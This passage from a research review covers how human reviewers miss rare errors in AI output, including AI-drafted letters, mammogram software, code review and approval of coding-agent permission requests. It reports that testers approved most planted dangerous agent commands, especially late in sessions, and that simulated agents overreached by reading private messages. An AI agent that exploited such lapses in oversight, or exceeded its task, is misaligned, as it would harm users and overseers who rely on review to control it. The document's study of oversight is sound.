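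People judging news were also much more sceptical of headlines that went against their political views than of headlines that agreed with them, and showed no clear bias towards doubting the latter. The base rate of false headlines cannot explain this difference, because everyone saw the same ones. If people judge authenticity in the same way, they may be most likely to call a genuine video AI-made when they dislike what it shows. The data do not test this, because they cover only judgments of truth.

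### Training and stated suspicion

Training people to detect AI images usually involves showing them many AI images, which could lead them to expect such images more often. Kamali and colleagues gave 32 analysts a 30-minute presentation with 50 AI images and only 7 real ones. The analysts judged about 40 images before the presentation and another 40 after it, and about half of the images in each set were real.

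After the training, the analysts' *d′* was 0.36 higher. Their criterion moved 0.12 towards "AI", which could be chance (*p* = 0.23). With so few people, the data are compatible with anything from a slight shift the other way to a shift of about 0.3 towards "AI". The unequal examples evidently did not cause a dramatic increase in suspicion, but they may have caused a modest one.

In the study by Kamali and colleagues, average accuracy across the two groups rose after training from about 64% to 67% for real photographs and from about 78% to 86% for AI images. These averages agree closely with the reported changes in *d′* and *c*. The study had no untrained group, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Kamali and colleagues also report a gain of 14.2 percentage points on real photographs, but their figures do not support one that large. One group judged image set A before the training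 and set B after it, and the other group judged the sets in the opposite order. The 14.2 points are the difference between the two groups' changes. Since both groups had the training, that difference mainly reflects which set was harder.

The presentation explained its examples, which may have limited any shift towards answering "AI". Its seven real images had flaws such as compression marks and poor focus, to teach analysts that a flaw does not prove a picture is AI-made. The analysts also did not judge the 57 images one by one and learn the answers, unlike people in the experiments where a high share of targets made them readier to report one.

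Other training has made people more suspicious of genuine images. Kamali and colleagues cite a study by Chen and colleagues in which training raised accuracy on AI-generated faces by nearly 20 percentage points but lowered accuracy on real faces by 5. In two other studies they cite, people also became better at detecting fake faces and worse at recognising real ones. If only 10% of faces are AI-generated and both errors are equally bad, a 5-point loss on real faces outweighs a 20-point gain on AI-generated ones.

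People's own accounts of their suspicion can be misleading. At the end of Li's study, the researchers asked participants which answer they tended to choose when they couldn't decide. Of those who had judged everyday scenes, 70% said "AI-generated", as did 89% of those who had judged subjects such as wars and disasters. Li and colleagues see this as a crisis of trust. Yet across the whole study, both groups correctly accepted about 80% of real images, while the everyday-scenes group recognised only 58% of AI images and the other group, which had reported more suspicion, only 40%.

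The confidence ratings suggest that participants were often unsure but did not follow their stated rule. Some of the images were scans or photographs of printed or displayed pictures, and participants felt somewhat or very certain about only 23% of their answers on these. If they had chosen "AI" as often as they claimed when in doubt, they would have called well over half of these images AI-made, but they did so for about a third. Surveys that ask people how suspicious they are may therefore overestimate how often they reject genuine images. Similarly, Altay's participants lost trust in the news without clearly changing how they rated headlines.

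### Warnings and news coverage

Most people learn about deepfakes from warnings and news reports, not from a series of labelled examples. A warning can make viewers think fakes are more common, even if it gives no numbers, by raising a possibility they had not considered. If that is its only effect, viewers should correctly identify more fakes and also mistake more real material for fakes, while becoming no better or worse at telling the two apart.

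Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow found roughly this pattern in two online experiments in 2020, reported in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022). In the first, 1,396 people watched an actor play a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake version. Some participants in each group also saw a warning, placed above the video, that computers can now convincingly make people appear to say things they never said. Everyone later rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake.

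The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real recording, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants could not tell the two versions apart with or without the warning. Among people who saw the deepfake, the share who agreed that it was one rose from 24% to 35%, but suspicion of the real recording rose at least as much, so the increase does not show better detection.

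The second experiment used a genuine clip from 2002 in which the Republican politician Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The warning raised the share of people who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24% to 35%. It also lowered the share who correctly said that Romney had once supported access to abortion by 14 percentage points.

Participants may have come to think deepfakes were more common, which would plausibly explain these results, but Ternovski and colleagues did not ask them about this. The warning appeared directly above the video, so people may have taken it as a hint about that clip. The researchers also chose the Romney clip because his statement was unusual for a Republican, which gave viewers another reason to doubt it. A warning read days earlier, or shown with an unsurprising video, could have much less effect.

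Still, when the evidence is weak, a small change in how common people believe fakes are could have a noticeable effect. The increase from 24% to 35% corresponds to a shift of 0.3 in the criterion. For an ideal judge with a *d′* of 0.5, a rise in the perceived share of fakes from 10% to about 11.5% would cause this shift. Real people adjust less than an ideal judge, so they would need a larger change in belief.

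There were plenty of warnings about deepfakes even before the current generation of AI tools. In March 2021, Ternovski and colleagues searched Google News for articles about deepfakes on five popular American news sites. They found 11,700, of which 62.5% contained words such as "threat", "danger" or "risk". A reader of these articles could easily conclude that deepfakes were common, although the researchers note that political deepfakes were then fairly rare.

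News coverage may also direct suspicion towards particular sources. *How news coverage of misinformation shapes perceptions and trust* describes two experiments in which such coverage, most of which explicitly blamed social media, made people trust news on social media less and print news more. The finding concerns trust in news, not judgments of authenticity. If it extends to those judgments, reports about large amounts of AI content on social media could make people more likely to doubt genuine videos there and more willing to accept AI-written text in a newspaper.

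Knowing that a machine may be involved can also improve accuracy. In one study Ramos reviewed, 21 women held text conversations and then judged whether their partner was a person or an AI. Accuracy was 85% when the researchers had told them beforehand that the partner might be an AI chatbot, and 52% when they had not. In a conversation, people who know what to look for can watch for it or ask a revealing question, but a viewer cannot question a video. The sample was tiny, and an overall accuracy score does not show whether the participants who had been told were also more likely to mistake a person for a machine.

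### Genuine work under suspicion

Officials can mistake real footage for fake, with serious consequences. Ternovski and colleagues describe the case of a Pennsylvania woman accused of making a deepfake of high school cheerleaders vaping. The arresting officer later said he had judged the footage to be fake with his "naked eye". Video forensics experts who examined it found no evidence of manipulation.

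False accusations that a writer, artist or student used AI are harder to confirm. An admission can settle a correct accusation, but a person who did not use AI may have no way to prove it. Drafts and recordings of the work in progress help, though many people do not keep them. There are therefore likely to be many more false accusations than have been proven.

Experiments can measure error rates because the researchers know who wrote each text. In a study by Fiedler and Döpke, included in Ramos's review, 63 lecturers correctly recognised 64% of human-written academic texts and took the other 36% for machine-written. If 20 of 100 theses were machine-written and these lecturers judged them at the same rates, they would suspect about 11 of the machine-written theses and 29 of the human-written ones. If 50 were machine-written, they would suspect about 28 of those and 18 of the human-written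 ones, so almost four in ten suspected students would still have written their own work.

Lecturers who have to choose between "AI" and "human" in an experiment can say "AI" on a slight suspicion, with no consequences for anyone, but most would presumably want more evidence before accusing a student of misconduct. The share of students who face a false accusation should therefore be much lower than 36%.

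A stricter criterion for calling a thesis machine-written would not make lecturers' judgments much more useful. With a *d′* of about 0.5, lecturers who limited false accusations to 1% of human-written theses would catch only about 4% of machine-written ones. If a fifth of theses were machine-written, about half of their accusations would still be wrong.

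## Finding errors in machine output when errors are rare

As AI systems improve, the letters they draft for doctors contain fewer mistakes. The prevalence effect predicts that a doctor who signs off these letters will then miss a larger share of the mistakes that remain. A lecturer who looks for machine-written theses is in the opposite situation, because such theses are becoming more common.

Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 letters for a hospital and 10% of them, or 100 letters, contain an error. A reviewer who misses 10% of the faulty letters lets 10 through. A better system then drafts 10,000 letters, of which 1% contain an error. There are again 100 faulty letters, but the reviewer now misses 30% of them and lets 30 through.

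| | Older system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Letters with an error | 100 | 100 |
| Share of errors missed | 10% | 30% |
| Errors let through | 10 | 30 |
| Errors let through per 1,000 letters | 10 | 3 |
| Letters read per error caught | 11 | 143 |

The rise in misses in this example is invented but plausible. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, the miss rate rose about fourfold, though prevalence also fell further than it does here.

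Each patient is still safer with the better system, because the chance that a letter contains an unnoticed error falls from 1% to 0.3%. The total number of errors matters more to the hospital, which has to deal with 30 instead of 10. The total also matters more when one error can harm everybody, as when a flaw in a program lets an attacker into a whole network. But if people would otherwise have written the extra 9,000 letters, a fair comparison has to include the errors they would have made.

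Someone who reads 143 letters for every error caught may reasonably decide to read faster. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models this decision. The chance that an error stays unfound falls exponentially with checking time, and the reviewer weighs that time against the harm done by errors that get through. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if nobody catches it. At an error rate of 10%, the best policy is to check each item for about 12 minutes, which misses 8.5% of errors. At 1%, it is to check each item for about 50 seconds, which misses 85%.

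Checking all 10,000 letters for 12 minutes each would take about 1,900 more hours and save only about 750 hours of later work, so a reviewer who checks less as errors become rarer is not necessarily careless. But the model assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate and cares about all the consequences of a missed error, which often fall on someone else. Lijo also had an AI model check AI-drafted financial briefs to test what happens when a reviewer is wrong about the error rate. When the prompt gave a tenth of the true error rate, the AI checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. People may react less strongly to an understated error rate.

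### Criterion, complacency and lack of time

After reading many good machine-written letters, a reviewer may need stronger evidence to call a sentence wrong (a higher criterion), and so read a faulty sentence but accept it. In automation complacency, the reviewer doesn't check the sentence properly because the machine has usually been right. A reviewer may also miss errors because there are too many letters and too little time.

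Complacency resembles the low quitting threshold in the visual search experiments, since in both cases people stop looking too soon. But complacency depends on the machine's track record, so it should disappear if the reviewer believed a colleague had written the same letters.

Hit and false-alarm rates alone may not separate these causes. A reviewer who reports 74% of errors and 26% of correct items has a *d′* of 1.3 and a criterion of zero. If this reviewer passes half the items unread and treats the rest as before, the rates fall to 37% and 13%, the calculated *d′* falls to 0.8, and the criterion rises to +0.73. The reviewer seems to have become stricter about what counts as an error, but has only stopped reading half the items. The drop in *d′* suggests that items may have been skipped, and a record of what the reviewer opened or looked at would confirm it.

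An experiment could separate all three causes by using the same letters with the same planted errors and independently varying the share of letters with an error, whether reviewers think a reliable machine or a colleague wrote them, and the time available for each letter. A criterion shift should depend on the share of letters with an error and leave *d′* roughly unchanged. Complacency should appear mainly when reviewers think a machine wrote the letters, and lack of time should matter whoever they think wrote them.

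Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, came close to isolating the criterion in a field experiment. Workers on a medical labelling platform looked for blast cells, which made up 20% of the unlabelled images in every condition. The platform mixed in other images on which workers received feedback, and blast cells made up either 20% or 50% of those. Workers in the 50% group missed fewer blast cells among the unlabelled images. Neither true prevalence nor complacency can explain the difference, because blast cells were equally common in both groups' unlabelled images and no machine had judged those images first.

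Epping's team also reanalysed Trueblood's earlier blood-cell data and found that adding reviewers doesn't always help. When 10% of cells were blasts, individuals missed 51% of them, and a majority vote of seven people missed even more. Voting cancels random mistakes, but these people were all biased in the same direction. An office where any one reviewer can stop a faulty letter doesn't depend on a majority, but reviewers with the same habits will still tend to miss the same errors.

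The idea of complacency comes from human-factors research on pilots and other people who supervise automatic equipment. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recounts Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation turns people into supervisors while depriving them of the practice they need to step in when it fails. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises an influential 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which describes complacency as giving less attention to what a machine is handling. The review also found that complacency grows when people have several tasks at once, according to *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026). Lack of time can therefore cause complacency as well as be mistaken for it.

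### Mammograms with AI cues

When someone checks machine output for errors, a reliable machine leaves few to find, so complacency is hard to separate from the prevalence effect. Mammography is different because cancer can be rare whether or not the software that looks for it is accurate. Kunar, Watson and colleagues had people search mammograms for cancers and found the usual prevalence effect. They then added computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, correct marks reduced the prevalence effect, but wrong ones led people to miss more cancers.

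That pattern suggests over-reliance, since rarity alone would not make people miss more cancers on the images that the software got wrong. Trust may not be the only reason. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, note that a conspicuous mark captures attention, so people may look at the wrong place even if they don't believe the software. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports experiments in which people who were told not to use the marks still made more misses and false alarms when a mark was wrong. When cancers were less common, the warning reduced false alarms but not misses.

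Information about the software's accuracy can also do harm. In an experiment with 645 trained participants, those who knew how accurate their AI assistant was detected cancer less well and raised more false alarms than those who didn't, according to the University of Warwick's *AI overreliance results in less accurate cancer diagnosis*. Melina Kunar, who led the study, attributes this to over-reliance. A stricter criterion for reporting cancer cannot explain the result, because it would have produced fewer false alarms.

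Experienced readers are also vulnerable. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), 10 readers from the NHS breast screening programme judged 60 mammograms without AI, and again six weeks later with it. Forty of the women had cancer, and the AI had missed 14 of the cancers. The readers' median detection rate for those 14 fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Cancer was equally common in both rounds, so prevalence can't explain the fall.

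The AI had also wrongly marked 14 healthy women as suspicious. If the readers had simply followed the AI, they would have raised more false alarms on these cases in the second round, but the median false-alarm rate fell from 79% to 61%. Readers reported cancer less often both in these cases and in the cancers the AI had missed, so part of the change may be a general shift towards caution about recalling women. The AI round also always came second, which may have affected the results. In the cancer cases the AI had missed, readers' eyes paused 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. That change is small compared with the large drop in detection, and it doesn't show whether they looked at the tumour.

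Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers had little experience of working with AI. They had not spent years with software that was nearly always right, so complacency could be worse in routine screening than in this test.

A study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, tried to build trust before introducing errors. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. The study shows how strongly a suggestion can influence a radiologist, but because 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, it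 doesn't show what happens when errors are rare.

Software can also make targets more common among the cases a person checks by filtering out those unlikely to contain one. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* considers AI that removes the mammograms most likely to be normal. For example, if the AI removed 30% of mammograms without removing any that showed cancer, the share with cancer among the rest would rise from 5 to about 7 per 1,000. The prevalence effect would then lead radiologists to report cancer slightly more readily.

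### Checking what language models write

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. They found that people were widely aware that generative AI makes mistakes, and many respondents said they compared its answers with other online sources. Because a survey can't show how many mistakes people find, researchers measure this by planting errors and counting the ones people catch.

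In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). They missed factual errors about as often as omissions. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts checking AI ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the planted ratings that were off by four points, but only 29% of those off by two.

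Those rates give a *d′* of about 1.1 and a criterion of +0.72, even though errors were common, with a quarter of the ratings wrong. The 10% miss rate in the hospital letters example is therefore optimistic for subtle mistakes. When reviewers already miss more than half the errors, the prevalence effect can't raise the miss rate as much.

If the same experts checked 10,000 items with an error rate of 1%, they would catch 44 errors and raise 990 false alarms, so only about 4% of their objections would be right. An editor who got this feedback would soon become more reluctant to object. In *EduPanel*, noticing an error often made no difference. The experts revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing a wrong AI rating and 17% after seeing a correct one.

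Programmers also miss errors when errors are common. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people six Python tasks each, with a coding agent that wrote a function and applied it directly to the file. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and faulty in four. Automatic checks detected the fault in two of the faulty tasks and missed it in the other two. Participants knew that code could pass the checks and still be wrong, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 undetected faults (39%). In 79% of the cases where they failed to fix the fault and gave a valid confidence rating, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

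Lack of time was probably not the main reason participants missed faults, because they decided for themselves when a task was finished. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of that difference is the time it takes to make a repair. Skill also mattered, with beginners fixing 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers fixing 57%.

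The order of the tasks gives some direct evidence of complacency. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they completed one correct task in between. A single success seems to have been enough to relax them, but those 11 tasks came from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. Dissanayake and colleagues found that the difference remained statistically significant after they adjusted for this, though it still needs a larger test. Participants also fixed 51% of hidden faults in the second half of the experiment, after seeing which of their first three solutions had failed, up from 28% in the first half. Practice may account for part of that improvement.

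### Code review under heavy volume

In software companies, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague usually reviews it before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, when AI wrote about 90% of them.

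The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew only by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a human-written comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that a human approved without comment stayed at about half. Automatic reviewers' coverage rose from about 19% to 84%.

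This seems to reflect a lack of time more than a reluctance to check AI code in particular. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, human reviewers were no less likely to look at the AI-written ones and left about 9% more comments on them. Reviewers who trusted AI code too much would presumably comment less. But people may have been complacent in another way, by approving changes quickly once they saw that an automatic reviewer had passed them.

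In a sample of 224 organisations, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that pull requests that used AI were typically 8 percentage points less likely to have a human review than those that did not. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on pull requests that used AI, and to 46% on the others. The large fall in both groups again suggests that volume matters more than trust in AI. The 8-point gap is not adjusted for who wrote the code or how large the change was, which may be why He's team found no such gap.

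Despite the thinner review, the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. The number of these reverts per developer did rise, by an estimated factor of 1.4, but total pull requests per developer rose more, by a factor of 1.8. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is weaker evidence about missed errors, because a missed error leads to a revert only if someone later notices the problem, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change:

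share reverted = share faulty × share of faults missed in review × share of missed faults later noticed and undone.

Suppose 10% of changes used to be faulty and reviewers missed 20% of the faults. If AI has reduced the faulty share to 5% but reviewers now miss 40% of the faults, then 2% of changes are merged with a fault in both cases. The share of changes that get reverted stays the same, even though reviewers miss faults twice as often. If the number of changes has also doubled, twice as many faults would be merged.

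Programmers also often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, faster than pull requests overall. He et al. could not tell whether these fixed old defects or new ones in AI-written code. They found that developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change, which is mildly reassuring. None of these figures include faults that nobody has noticed, such as a security hole that no attacker has yet found.

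The extra comments on AI-written code may also mean that people see more errors in a text because they know a machine made it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. The team led by He found no difference in rounds. Neither result shows an effect of the label, since AI-written code may really contain more problems or be harder to follow.

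A proper test would give reviewers identical text, some of it with planted errors, and tell a randomly chosen half of the reviewers that AI wrote it. Suspicion alone would make them flag more text, whether or not it was wrong (a shift in the criterion), while more careful reading would make them better at telling errors from correct text (a higher *d′*). The mammogram experiments suggest that people who believe the AI is good might instead check less.

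### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents run commands on a user's computer, and many ask for permission first. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because if 99% of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests.

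To measure misses directly, Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the time when the dangerous command appeared early in a session, but about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

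The prevalence effect would predict the decline over a session, since testers had seen only routine requests until then. Boredom, growing trust in the agent and a wish to finish would also produce it. Testers who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 requests, in which case the late group would have been less careful from the start. The overall figure may exaggerate the problem in real work, because the testers were not protecting their own files. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it was making the automatic check the default in its product.

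The habitual key presses that Fleck and Mitroff described may matter more when users review an agent's requests than in most kinds of review, because users give the same answer repeatedly. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were tired or rushed. The paper warns that repeated approval may therefore not mean growing trust, which matters if a system uses past approvals to decide what to allow.

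People refuse more when bad requests are common, at least when separate experiments are compared. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, for example by reading the user's private messages. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 60% of these and allowed 94% of the actions the task required. They did far better than Anthropic's testers, but the higher share of bad actions is only one possible reason, because the actions were also easier to understand and there were only 18 of them.

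A comparison within Yan's experiment doesn't support the prevalence effect. For another group of 44 people, an AI model automatically approved eight routine requests and passed on the other 10, including all seven that went too far. Bad requests therefore made up 70% of what this group saw, compared with 39% for the group that saw everything. The prevalence effect predicts that this group would approve a smaller share of the bad requests, but they approved 46%, compared with 40% in the other group. The difference is small, and people have little chance to learn how common bad requests are from only 10 requests. Some may also have been less careful because they knew a model was screening the requests, which would be complacency about the safeguard rather than the agent.

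People were not more careful when they received fewer requests. Yan let a third group set their own rules in advance, which cut the average number of requests from 18 to 11. This group approved 67% of the bad requests they saw. This is partly because people who had banned a type of action never saw requests for it, so the more permissive participants answered those requests. Still, the result is hard to explain by workload alone.

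### The legal duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that human overseers can stay aware of their own possible tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

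These duties do not apply yet. In 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying human oversight and other requirements, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. The rules for high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as tools for screening job applicants and marking exams, now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which include most software for reading mammograms, follow in 2028. Ordinary coding assistants and drafting tools are generally not high-risk, so the oversight duty will not cover most people who review code or edit AI-written text.

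Awareness may not be enough even where the duty applies. In the mammogram experiments, researchers told some participants not to use the software's marks. These participants knew about the danger, but when cancers were less common they missed as many as before. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch.

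## Methods for helping reviewers catch rare errors

Warning people that they may miss rare targets does little, so researchers have tried changing the search task itself, mostly without success. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes in 2007, including slowing people's responses and adding a second searcher. Only one of the seven, adding bursts of frequent targets, helped people detect rare ones, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Later researchers used eye trackers to show people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at, but that didn't help either (*Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*).

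A remedy may reduce misses just by making reviewers more willing to flag something as an error, so a fall in misses is hard to interpret without knowing how false alarms changed. No one seems to have tested these remedies with people who review AI output, so their value there can only be inferred.

### Bursts of frequent targets

In the one approach that worked in 2007, people searched 1,000 simulated X-rays of luggage, 2% of which contained a target, and got no feedback. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 bags into this search. Half the bags in each burst contained a target, and people learned after each bag whether they had been right. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, report that the miss rate was then no higher for the rare targets than for the frequent ones. But false alarms rose too, and *d′*, which measures how well people distinguish bags with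 targets from bags without them, stayed about the same. The bursts had lowered the criterion for reporting a target, and they required people to search 400 extra bags.

Caruso and colleagues suggest that people who get feedback only during the bursts use them to estimate how common targets are overall. Two later studies, one with cytologists (who examine cells for signs of cancer) and one with the newly trained airport screeners, found that bursts also raised *d′*. Chen and Howe think bursts raise *d′* only with material for which rarity had lowered it.

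It is unclear how often people need a burst. Chen and Howe cite evidence that the effect wears off within a few dozen displays, but Wolfe found no sign of fading over hours or days in judgments of skin lesions. Both could be true if the effect fades as people see more displays with few targets, rather than simply with time.

A hospital could try this with the doctors who sign off AI-drafted letters. Each session might start with 40 old letters, half of them with a known error, and the doctor would see the answer after each one. If the effect lasts for only a few dozen letters, the practice could take as long as the real reviewing.

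### Known targets in the stream

An alternative is to scatter known targets among the real items. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods with 102 students who searched for a T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 real displays. Some students also got a burst of 50 displays halfway through, half of them with a T. Others got 50 extra displays, all with a T, scattered among the real ones. Both groups found more of the Ts in the real displays than they did without the extra ones, and the two methods worked about equally well.

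False alarms did not rise, which Becker and colleagues take as a sign of better sensitivity. That inference is weak on its own, because there were hardly any false alarms to begin with. In a later experiment, hits rose from 69% to 74%. A criterion shift could produce that increase while raising a false-alarm rate of 1% only to about 1.5%, a change that is easy to miss.

Eye movements provide better evidence. In another experiment, 32 students looked for either a T or an O among Ls and Qs, and 80% of the targets were of one kind. Students looked first at letters resembling the more common target. The share of targets they missed because they never looked at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, although they inspected no more letters overall. Their better search order counts as a real gain in sensitivity to that kind of target.

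However, this gain doesn't carry over to other kinds of targets. When all the scattered targets were of one kind, students became no better at finding the other kind. Wolfe and colleagues similarly found in 2007 that frequent tools helped people find a rare tool, but a water bottle in 44% of displays did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* likewise concludes that adding unimportant targets is not a good remedy.

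Feedback helped but was not essential. Students who never learned which displays were extra still found more of the common kind of target, so Becker and colleagues think the method works mainly by making targets seem more frequent.

Many airports already use threat image projection software, which inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag and afterwards tells the screener that the threat was not real. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system, and screeners found the work more engaging. Those airports may have differed from the others in ways besides the software, and the performance data are classified.

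The inserted pictures do not always look real. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners at a European airport rate 600 of them. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the pictures projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those projected onto bags.

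Screeners recognise some of the inserted threat images as artificial, and may learn to look for flaws in the images instead of for weapons. The airport's 88% hit rate on these images may therefore overstate how many real threats its screeners would find. This matters because under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate is too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

Errors planted in AI output would raise the same problems. Seeding AI-drafted letters with misspelled drug names would probably train doctors to find misspellings, but the model's real mistakes are more likely to be fluent sentences that give the wrong dose. The best source of seeds is probably a collection of errors that the same system has made, which would need regular updates because a new model may make different mistakes. Unlike a projected gun, which exists only on a screen, a planted error in a letter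 or a program can also reach a patient or a customer if the reviewer misses it and nobody removes it.

### Catch trials compared with a second reader

Chen and Howe tested whether seeded cases could replace the second reader in breast screening. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe copied this arrangement with students, who looked for a faint T on a noisy background. In the alternative arrangement, only one student viewed each real image, and students used the time saved to view "catch trials", extra images that always contained a T. These raised the share of images with a T from 4% to 44%. The students knew about the extra images and their purpose, as radiologists would need to know.

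Students searched for 22.8 seconds before giving up when they saw catch trials, compared with 13.5 seconds when they didn't. Hits went up, and false alarms probably did too. Chen and Howe put the odds at about 11 to 1 that the criterion was lower with catch trials, but at only about 3 to 1 that *d′* was higher. In a second experiment, which used blurred discs that looked more like tumours, catch trials raised both hits and false alarms, and *d′* was about the same with or without them. Chen and Howe therefore could not recommend a clinical trial.

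The lenient final decision rule may have contributed to the shift. With catch trials, an image that a student had marked as suspicious counted as positive if either of two reviewers agreed. One reader with catch trials did about as well as two readers without them. The study didn't compare catch trials with a single reader working alone, so they may still help.

### What a forced shift costs

Planted errors do not change the number of real ones, so a reviewer who objects more readily because of them is acting as though missing an error had become worse. An organisation may want this, but it should know that the reviewer will also object to correct work more often.

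Suppose a reviewer with a *d′* of 2 reads 10,000 AI-drafted letters, of which 100 contain an error, and misses 30 of the 100. At that criterion, the reviewer also flags about 690 correct letters. If planted errors lower the criterion until the reviewer misses only 10, false alarms rise to about 2,340, or about 80 more for each extra error caught. For a reviewer with a *d′* of 3, the same drop in misses adds about 18 false alarms per extra error caught.

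Eighty false alarms may be acceptable if each takes a minute to resolve and the error could have poisoned someone, but that is far too many for catching a typing mistake in an internal memo.

### False feedback, motivation and rewards

Even false feedback can shift the criterion. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, 60 people without medical training searched 500 mammograms, 4% of which showed a cancer. After each block, some read that most people miss 20% of cancers but that they were missing about 40%. They then missed far fewer cancers than people who got no feedback, but they also raised more false alarms, and their *d′* did not change. Telling people they were doing better than average had no effect.

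The researchers then gave people false feedback about both kinds of error, hoping to reduce both. Misses did not fall, and false alarms rose.

An employer could hardly use this method for long, because reviewers would eventually compare their supposed miss rates with what audits found. An organisation that plants errors can use an honest version by telling reviewers what share they actually missed, which would probably surprise many of them.

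The same paper also tested whether motivation helps. People who signed a pledge to do their best missed fewer rare letters, but a pledge made no difference for people searching mammograms, perhaps because they already understood why the task mattered. Stressing the medical importance of the search reduced the number of cancers missed. With only 20 people in each condition, these differences between tasks are not very reliable.

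Being watched slightly reduces how often people miss rare targets. Miyazaki (2015), in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, filmed students as they looked for tools among other objects. When 2% of displays contained a tool, students missed 30.7% of the tools when filmed and 33.4% when not filmed. False alarms did not rise measurably. Filming helped about as much when tools were common, so it did not shrink the prevalence effect, which is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare.

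Rewarding people for finding rare targets has produced mixed results. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, had people look for three possible targets, some much rarer than others, and gave them points towards a £25 lottery. People found rare targets faster and missed fewer of them when rarer targets earned more points than when all targets earned the same. A target's frequency still had a larger effect than its point value. Hadjipanayi and colleagues note that one earlier study restored detection of rare targets with rewards, but two others contradict it.

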